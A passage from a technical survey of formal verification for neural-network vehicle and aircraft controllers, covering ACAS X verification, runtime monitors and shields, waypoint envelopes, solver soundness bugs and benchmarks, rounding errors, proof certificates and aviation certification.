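Most solvers cannot read such a query, because conditions like p ≥ v²/10 are curved and the solvers accept only linear ones. The formulas also combine many cases with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues wrote a second method, Mosaic, to deal with both problems:

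1. It encloses each curved limit between straight pieces.
2. It divides the inputs into regions and collects all the unsafe outputs for each region into one linear query. An ordinary solver, nnenum, then has to analyse each region only once. For the aircraft networks below, simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, and Mosaic produced about 19,000.
3. It checks each counterexample against the original curved limits, because the straight pieces can cause false alarms. Around any counterexample there is a region in which the network is linear, so Z3 can search that region with only the network's inputs as unknowns.

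The third step makes Mosaic complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions.

The main test used a set of networks, each with 270 ReLUs, that give vertical advisories to aircraft. Teuber and colleagues took the invariant and envelope from an earlier proof about ACAS X. They considered intruders in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet, and times from 40 to 6 seconds before a near collision. Each row of the table covers a different previous advisory.

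| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proven safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Proven safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
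| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network advises the wrong vertical direction. It first advises a climb, then a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, which leads to an avoidable near collision six seconds later.

The two positive results are narrow. Teuber and colleagues left out the advisory "clear of conflict", as earlier work had done, so the proofs do not show that the network warns the pilot whenever it should. They also found counterexamples for intruders that climb or descend, even after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's third step because the straight pieces alone produced false alarms.

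In a smaller experiment, they trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because some unlikely gusts could make it fail. They found this only through verification.

### Replacing a command while the vehicle moves

Engineers can also use the envelope to guard an unverified network with a runtime monitor, a small program that checks each command before the vehicle carries it out. If the command lies in the envelope, the monitor passes it on. Otherwise it substitutes a command from a fallback controller, which the proof has shown to be safe.

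If the car is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the network commands it to hold its speed, the monitor replaces the command with full braking. At 60 m, the monitor would allow the same command.

The network itself needs no proof because the invariant argument applies to the commands that reach the vehicle, and the network can only propose them. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof. The monitor only evaluates a few inequalities with known numbers, which takes far less computation than searching a whole region of inputs. But the guarantee still depends on accurate sensors and a vehicle that moves as the model predicts. ModelPlex can generate a second monitor that compares the observed motion with the model, though it detects a discrepancy only after it has occurred.

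A monitor can also stop the vehicle from getting anywhere. Suppose the waypoint lies behind a parked lorry and the network keeps commanding the car to drive straight on. The monitor brakes in time, then brakes again whenever the car tries to move forward, so the car stays safe but never reaches the waypoint. Kouskoulas and colleagues had developed a verified fallback controller for aircraft before they recognised that it and the main controller could interfere with each other in this way. This led them to study direct guarantees for the network, and the experiment by Genin and colleagues came out of that project.

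Shielding is a less disruptive alternative for networks that score several actions. As Prebet and colleagues describe it, the shield removes the actions outside the envelope and selects the remaining action that the network scores highest. If accelerating is outside the envelope but holding speed is inside it, the car does not have to brake hard. A shield cannot guarantee that the car reaches its destination, because the network may keep choosing safe actions that never get it there.

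### A monitor that rejects turns away from the waypoint

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, wrote an envelope that also covers steering. A planner gives the robot each waypoint with a speed range and the curvature of the arc leading to it. The robot has to stay within a tolerance ε of that arc. With the waypoint x metres ahead and y metres to the left, a curvature k (positive for left turns) is acceptable only if

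|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε

For a waypoint 10 m ahead and 5 m to the right (y = −5), with a tolerance of 1 m, the condition permits only right turns with a radius between about 10.3 and 15.5 m.

A second condition limits the acceleration so that the robot has enough distance to reach the permitted speed range, much as the braking car needs enough distance to stop. Bohrer and colleagues proved that under these conditions the robot stays near its path and has a permitted speed whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. They left obstacle avoidance to the planner, which has to choose a clear path.

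They also proved a liveness property, meaning that the robot can still reach its goal. However long it has been driving, if it is moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some series of permitted accelerations will take it there at a permitted speed. The proof uses the squared distance to the waypoint, which has to keep falling. The property rules out an envelope so strict that the robot has to get stuck, but it does not guarantee that an untrusted controller will choose the right accelerations.

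The team tested the monitor in AirSim, a driving simulator, with conventional controllers and human drivers in place of neural networks. The fallback was full braking. The table shows how often the monitor's two checks failed for the best controller and for the human drivers, with a tolerance of 1 m.

| Course | Driver | Average speed | Command outside envelope | Motion outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
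| Medium turns | Controller | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Medium turns | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Controller | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | Controller | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The researchers observed no safety violations and write that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That is true for the controller on the two slower courses. On the fast course, the car's motion failed to match the model in two thirds of the checks, so the lack of violations there is mostly ordinary test evidence.

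### Which waypoints a vehicle can reach

Kopylov and colleagues include the heading on arrival in their definition of a feasible waypoint. They describe the vehicle by the centres of the tightest circles it can drive to the left and to the right, and the waypoint by the centres of the same two circles for a vehicle already there with the desired heading. The vehicle has arrived when both of its centres are close to the waypoint's centres.

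Feasibility therefore depends on geometry. A vehicle that has to turn left and then right to line up with the waypoint needs room to change from one circle to the other, so its left circle must not overlap the waypoint's right circle by more than a small tolerance. The mirrored condition applies to a right turn followed by a left, and further conditions exclude a vehicle that has driven past the waypoint or is heading back. A state that meets all these conditions is "safe", and a safe action keeps the vehicle in such states.

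Kopylov and colleagues proved two theorems in KeYmaera X. The first is that safe actions keep the vehicle in safe states. The second is that every safe state either counts as arrival or permits at least one safe steering command for some length of time. They conclude that the vehicle can be controlled to reach every feasible waypoint, but the theorems as stated do not guarantee progress, because a vehicle standing still in a safe state satisfies both. Bohrer and colleagues proved progress but guaranteed nothing about the vehicle's heading on arrival.

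The project also shows how the definition of safety affects a working vehicle. The team trained a network for an off-road army vehicle, and it reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints in a simple simulation. On the real vehicle, the planner often set waypoints that the original definition of feasibility excluded, so the team relaxed the definition and proved the theorems again.

The real vehicle also responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one, so the team retrained the network in a more realistic simulation. The proof, however, still assumes that the steering changes instantly. The monitor built from the proof worked in the simple simulation, but the team could not use it on the real vehicle.

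### Tolerating small violations

*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) used the envelope of Bohrer and colleagues to monitor a neural network in a racing-car simulator. On an L-shaped track, the car stayed close to the centre line, yet the monitor raised repeated alarms. Some came just after the car had passed a waypoint and before it received the next one. Others came when the car was not steering directly at the waypoint, for example when it gently corrected a large deviation. In the example above, a right turn with a radius of 20 m would cause such an alarm although it goes the right way. A fallback that reacted to every alarm would have interrupted a car that was driving well.

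Lin and colleagues therefore added a short reachability analysis, which the computer repeats in every control cycle, and divided the situations into three zones:

- Green: the command lies in the envelope, and the reachable set touches no obstacle or track edge. The car carries out the command.
- Yellow: the command lies outside the envelope, but the reachable set is clear. The car still carries out the command.
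- Red: the reachable set touches an obstacle or the edge. The fallback controller takes over.

Their fallback steers as well as brakes, planning several steps ahead to reach a recovery state that passes both checks. The network alone drove the car off two other tracks, whose curves were not in its training data. With the combined monitor, the fallback intervened near the edge and brought the car back.

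This arrangement interrupts the network less often but gives up part of the guarantee. In the yellow zone, the car is guaranteed to be safe only for the short period that the reachability analysis covers. The program finds recovery states by sampling, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proven it will always find one.

### A highway controller with no crashes in simulation

Prebet and colleagues used one envelope for monitoring, shielding and verification in a 2025 case study of motorway driving. The car drives in a single straight lane, and its network chooses whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate. The invariant extends that of the braking car. It requires that the controlled car can still stop without hitting the car in front, even if that car brakes as hard as any car can and the controlled car brakes only with its guaranteed minimum. The proof has no time limit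 and allows reaction time and braking power to vary within bounds.

The first network had two layers of 256 ReLUs and never crashed in 1,000 runs of the simulator supplied with the case study. The solver then took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions of counterexamples, and simulations based on them produced 538 crashes.

The simulator had hidden the fault because its other cars hardly ever braked. Prebet and colleagues changed this and repeated the test:

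| Simulator | Controller | Crashes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Network alone | 0% | 17.63 |
| Original | With monitor | 0% | 16.72 |
| Original | With shield | 0% | 17.63 |
| Other cars brake more | Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Other cars brake more | With monitor | 0% | 16.47 |
| Other cars brake more | With shield | 0% | 16.47 |

The monitor reduced the reward somewhat in the original simulator, where the network would not have crashed anyway. In the changed simulator, both the monitor and the shield prevented every crash without changing the network.

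The team then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, in traffic where the car in front sometimes made an emergency stop. It too completed 1,000 runs without a crash, this time in the simulator with more braking. The solver still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Simulations based on them produced 4,852 crashes in the original simulator and 8,713 in the one with more braking. One likely reason is that the simulator seems to start runs from only a small part of the permitted states, so neither the training nor the 1,000 test runs covered the rest.

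The researchers also checked whether full braking would have prevented these crashes, as the proof requires. In 181 cases in the original simulator and 40 in the changed one, the car still crashed. They attribute this to the simulator, which moves the cars in discrete time steps while the proof assumes continuous motion, so whether a crash occurs can depend on the length of the step. Before training, they had corrected another mismatch, in which the command to go faster raised a target speed, so a car travelling above that target would brake. They conclude that the simulator as supplied is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers.

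## Checking the solver, the arithmetic and the deployed code

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running its counterexample through the network. An UNSAT answer has no counterexample to run, so an engineer who accepts it relies on the solver's code and arithmetic being correct, and on the program on the vehicle computing the same function as the formula the solver analysed.

At VNN-COMP 2026, the solver Agate received 955 penalties, partly because of the late bug in its counterexamples. The organisers ran the networks on the inputs Agate submitted, and none of its SAT answers earned points. A false UNSAT answer is much harder to expose, because somebody has to find the counterexample that the solver missed.

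### How rounding can reverse a turn

Most solvers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the vehicle turns to the side with the higher score. For some input, the score for "left" is 1.01. The exact score for "right" is 1 plus five contributions of 0.004, or 1.02, so the vehicle should turn right. If the computer starts with 1 and adds the contributions one at a time, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00 after each addition, so "right" ends up with 1.00 and the vehicle turns left. If it adds the five contributions together first, it gets 0.02, then 1.02, and the vehicle turns right.

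Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits, so this happens only when the scores are much closer. With contributions of 0.00000005 and a "left" score of about 1.00000012, the decision again depends on the order of addition. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the same weights can produce a right turn on the engineers' workstation and a left turn on the vehicle.

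Rounding errors also accumulate. By a standard estimate, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 0.00000006 × the sum of the products' absolute values. If the absolute values of the 50 products entering a unit of an ACAS Xu network add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.0003. It is usually much smaller, but later layers can amplify it.

The solver's own calculations have the same problem. A careful solver rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its range always contains the exact result. Even then, the vehicle can still turn the wrong way. In the three-digit example, a careful solver that adds the small numbers first gets exactly 1.02 and proves that "right" wins, but a vehicle that adds the same numbers in the other order turns left.

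Researchers have produced such failures with real verifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard searched near the limits of what a complete verifier had certified for a trained network and found inputs that contradicted the verifier's claims. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues constructed networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what the verifier calculated.

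In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the exact real-number output, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain whatever the deployed program outputs. They built test networks that responded to features of the computing environment, such as the order and precision of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tried. Because the networks were designed to deceive, the result does not show how often rounding matters in an ordinary steering network.

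For an ordinary network, engineers can allow for rounding error with the margin recommended earlier for queries, and choose its size by estimating the largest rounding error from the network's actual weights. The estimate also helps them spot networks in which huge intermediate values nearly cancel, because the total size of the products, and therefore the estimate, is then very large.

### Counterexamples planted in advance

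Solvers can also have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2023, the solver Marabou reported UNSAT for every query about a set of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other solver could find a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known faults for *SoundnessBench*. For each fault, they chose a random point close to a corner of the permitted input region. They trained the network to give the wrong answer at that point by a small margin, and the right answer everywhere else that a search could reach. During training, a gradient-guided search looked for other violations. Correcting a new violation often brought back an old one, so they trained the network on the results of the 300 most recent rounds together.

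Afterwards, they ran a stronger search, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and discarded every planted counterexample it found. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. In one network, the regions extended 0.5 in each direction, but the planted points were on average only about 0.0003 away from an input with the right answer. They also added ordinary regions without planted faults, so that developers could not assume every answer should be SAT.

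Any UNSAT answer for a region with a planted counterexample is false. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, the solvers gave the following numbers of false answers, calculated from the published percentages:

| Solver | False UNSAT answers | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | Average pooling |
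| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The last two solvers did not support the vision transformers, which contain 20 of the planted counterexamples.

Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to auto_LiRPA, the library both use to calculate bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and outputs the mean of the values inside it. The library treated every window as if it moved by its own width, so it returned wrong bounds without warning when windows overlapped. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from how it interacts with the Gurobi optimiser, but nobody has identified the cause.

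The shared bug also shows why agreement between two solvers can be weak evidence. An engineer who checked α,β-CROWN's answer with NeuralSAT would have received the same false assurance from both. Comparing solvers that calculate their bounds with different code would be safer for a steering network.

The results are better for plain ReLU networks without pooling or attention layers, the kind that most steering studies use. The benchmark has 137 planted counterexamples in such networks, and no solver gave a false UNSAT answer for any of them. This does not prove that the solvers handle these networks correctly, because a solver that runs out of time gives no answer that could be wrong. On the ordinary regions of networks with three convolutional layers, for instance, α,β-CROWN proved only 17.5% of the properties when it split on units.

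### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP 2026

The yearly competition has since added a version of SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in that year's version was SAT, so any UNSAT answer probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, and the results suggest that 14 are UNSAT.

| Solver | SoundnessBench: UNSAT | SoundnessBench: SAT | SoundnessBench: penalties | Penalties in whole main track |
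|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 94 |

Elsewhere in the main track, nnenum received 58 penalties, ACT ten, SobolBox two, and NNV and Bright none. The totals include penalties for missing or invalid counterexamples, so NeuralSAT's 94 may not all be for false proofs. A single benchmark on classifying sentences accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's penalties and 54 of nnenum's, which suggests a recurring problem more than scattered errors.

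Some false proofs may also have gone unpunished, because the organisers penalise an UNSAT answer only if another solver produces a valid counterexample. On the vision-transformer benchmark from 2023, ACT reported UNSAT for all 200 instances and received full points, while the next-best solver, α,β-CROWN, solved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the instances that have one, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound solvers. ACT's answers may all be correct, but Marabou's unsound results in 2023 followed the same pattern.

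The scoring only partly discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a solver gains on average from any answer with more than a 94% chance of being right. That may be reasonable in a contest, but an engineer certifying a steering system needs to be much more than 94% sure.

### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule that the organisers introduced in 2026 to stop the tolerance allowed in earlier competitions from turning UNSAT queries into SAT ones. The submitted input must satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers ignore any outputs the solver supplied and calculate their own, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU.

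Take the query that looks for a turn command of −0.5 or below, and suppose a solver submits an input for which its own arithmetic gives −0.50001. The result depends on what the reference program calculates:

- At −0.50001, the counterexample is valid, and it refutes any solver that answered UNSAT.
- At −0.49995, the output misses the threshold by less than 0.0001. The solver receives full points, but the counterexample does not refute an UNSAT answer from another solver.
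- At −0.4998, the output misses by more than 0.0001, and the solver receives a penalty.

In the middle case, one solver can earn points for SAT and another for UNSAT on the same query. The organisers call this rule a compromise. The rule prevents a tolerance from enlarging the input region or overturning a correct proof, and solvers aren't penalised for tiny differences in arithmetic. But the reference program also rounds, so a borderline counterexample might pass with one version of it and fail with another. Fixing the version makes the decision repeatable, though it still depends on the software.

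Exact input limits can also cause solver errors. The number 0.6 has no exact binary form, and the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.600000024. If a query requires d ≤ 0.6 and the solver stores a counterexample at that limit as a 32-bit number, the stored value is just outside the region. The solver has to use the next smaller 32-bit number instead.

### Proofs that another program can check

When a solver answers UNSAT, it can record why no counterexample exists, so that a separate, much simpler program can check the record. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that does this for solvers based on linear programming and case splitting.

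The earlier steering query with distances up to 0.6 has a very short certificate. Let z be the number entering the second ReLU and q the number leaving it. The network's equations, with everything moved to one side, are:

- x − 3q − u = 0
- z − x − d + 1.2 = 0

The solver splits on the ReLU and records one piece of evidence for each case.

If the ReLU is inactive, q is 0 and the first equation becomes u = x. Since x is at least 0.2, u cannot be −0.5 or below.

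If the ReLU is active, there is a third equation, q − z = 0. The solver records the multipliers 1, 3 and 3, and the checker multiplies the three equations by them in that order and adds the results. The variables q and z cancel, leaving 3.6 − 2x − 3d − u = 0. With x at most 1, d at most 0.6 and u at most −0.5, the left side is at least 0.3, so it can't be zero.

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover both states of the ReLU and that each list of multipliers leads to a contradiction. It does not search, and it can avoid rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

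Certificates for real networks are much larger. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits for the first ACAS Xu property, so a certificate would have at least that many final cases. Each case would need a multiplier for every equation, and a network with 300 ReLUs has about 600 equations in this method. At eight bytes per number, the certificate would take up roughly 7 GB, unless the solver leaves out the zeros.

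The solver also has to justify the intermediate facts it derives, called lemmas. For example, if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, then its input is also at most 5. The earlier method stored every lemma with its own multipliers, even though the final contradiction never used many of these lemmas.

Isac and colleagues' program removes unused lemmas whenever the solver closes a case. It starts from the contradiction, finds the limits that the contradiction depends on, and then finds the lemmas that established those limits. It repeats this for each of those lemmas. It then looks for a smaller set of lemmas that still supports the same conclusion. The solver can delete all lemmas outside this set during the search to save memory.

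The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the solver's running time, although the solver became slightly faster on some benchmarks, possibly because of better data structures. These figures compare it with the earlier proof-producing method, so they leave out the overhead of recording a proof in the first place.

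A certificate would have exposed the pooling bug if the checker read the layer correctly. However, a certificate assumes the network is computed in exact real arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding on the vehicle. It also cannot show that the query expresses the right requirement. Few solvers produce certificates so far. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

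ACT includes a safeguard that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its calculated bounds. A sample outside the bounds proves that there is a bug, but the check can't prove that there are none.

### Changes after verification

Engineers often alter a network after verifying it. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time. Such changes can break a safety property like that of the example controller, u = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x + d − 1.2). For distances up to 0.6, its command never falls below −0.2, so it never turns sharply left when the waypoint is on the right.

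Suppose the vehicle's computer stores every weight and bias in four bits, which allows 16 values from −4 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. The weights 1 and −3 stay the same, but the bias of −1.2 becomes −1. When the waypoint is 162° to the right at 60% of the maximum distance (x = 0.9, d = 0.6), the original network outputs a command of 0. The quantised network outputs 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6, a sharp left turn. The proof is still correct for the original network, but it doesn't apply to the quantised network on the vehicle.

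With eight bits and the same range, −1.2 becomes −1.1875. The sum entering the second ReLU changes by 0.0125, so the command can change by at most three times that, or 0.0375. The original network had a margin of 0.3 above the threshold, so the property still holds and the engineers don't need a new search. With four bits, the command could change by up to 0.6, which exceeds the margin, so they have to run the query again. This calculation covers only the stored weights, but many quantised networks also round the values passed between layers.

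For larger networks, a solver can use the two-network queries in VNN-LIB 2.0 to bound the difference between the two versions. The latest release of NNV can also analyse ranges of weights instead of fixed ones, so one proof covers many slightly different networks.

Other changes affect different parts of the argument:

| Change | What engineers have to check again |
|---|---|
| Retraining, however brief | Every property of the network |
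| Quantisation or removal of weights | Every property, unless the margin exceeds the largest possible change |
| New processor, compiler or runtime | The estimate of rounding errors, and the decisions at stored inputs close to a threshold |
| New sensor scaling or units | The input region of every query |
| New rule for choosing among tied scores | The output conditions |
| New vehicle, load or control rate | Closed-loop proofs and control envelopes |

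The last row matters even if the network stays the same, because the proof depends on how the vehicle moves. Someone who alters the weights can also hide a wrong response outside the verified region while every proven property remains true, so engineers should confirm that the file on the vehicle is the one they verified.

### What aviation guidance accepts

Aviation already has rules for using mathematical proof on conventional software. The 2011 supplement DO-333, which the European standards body EUROCAE publishes as ED-216, lets a manufacturer replace some tests with formal analysis if the method is sound and the manufacturer justifies its assumptions. Some testing on the target computer is still necessary. By that standard, SobolBox's UNSAT answers would not count as formal analysis, and a manufacturer using a solver with a known rounding problem would have to argue that the problem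 cannot affect the result.

Neural networks fit these rules poorly because conventional certification traces each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do this for a single weight. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report on what formal methods could contribute, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Collins calls checking correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions.

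A benchmark that Collins supplied to VNN-COMP shows what such evidence looks like. Its networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The properties require the estimate to stay stable when sensor values change by 5% to 40%, to move in the right direction as the readings change, and to stay within an expected range under given conditions. In 2026, seven solvers settled all 62 instances, 17 of which were violations. However, planning maintenance is much less urgent than steering, and the benchmark does not involve aircraft motion.

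Rules written for machine learning are more recent. In 2019, EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE began joint work on a process standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, for aviation products that contain machine learning. EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.
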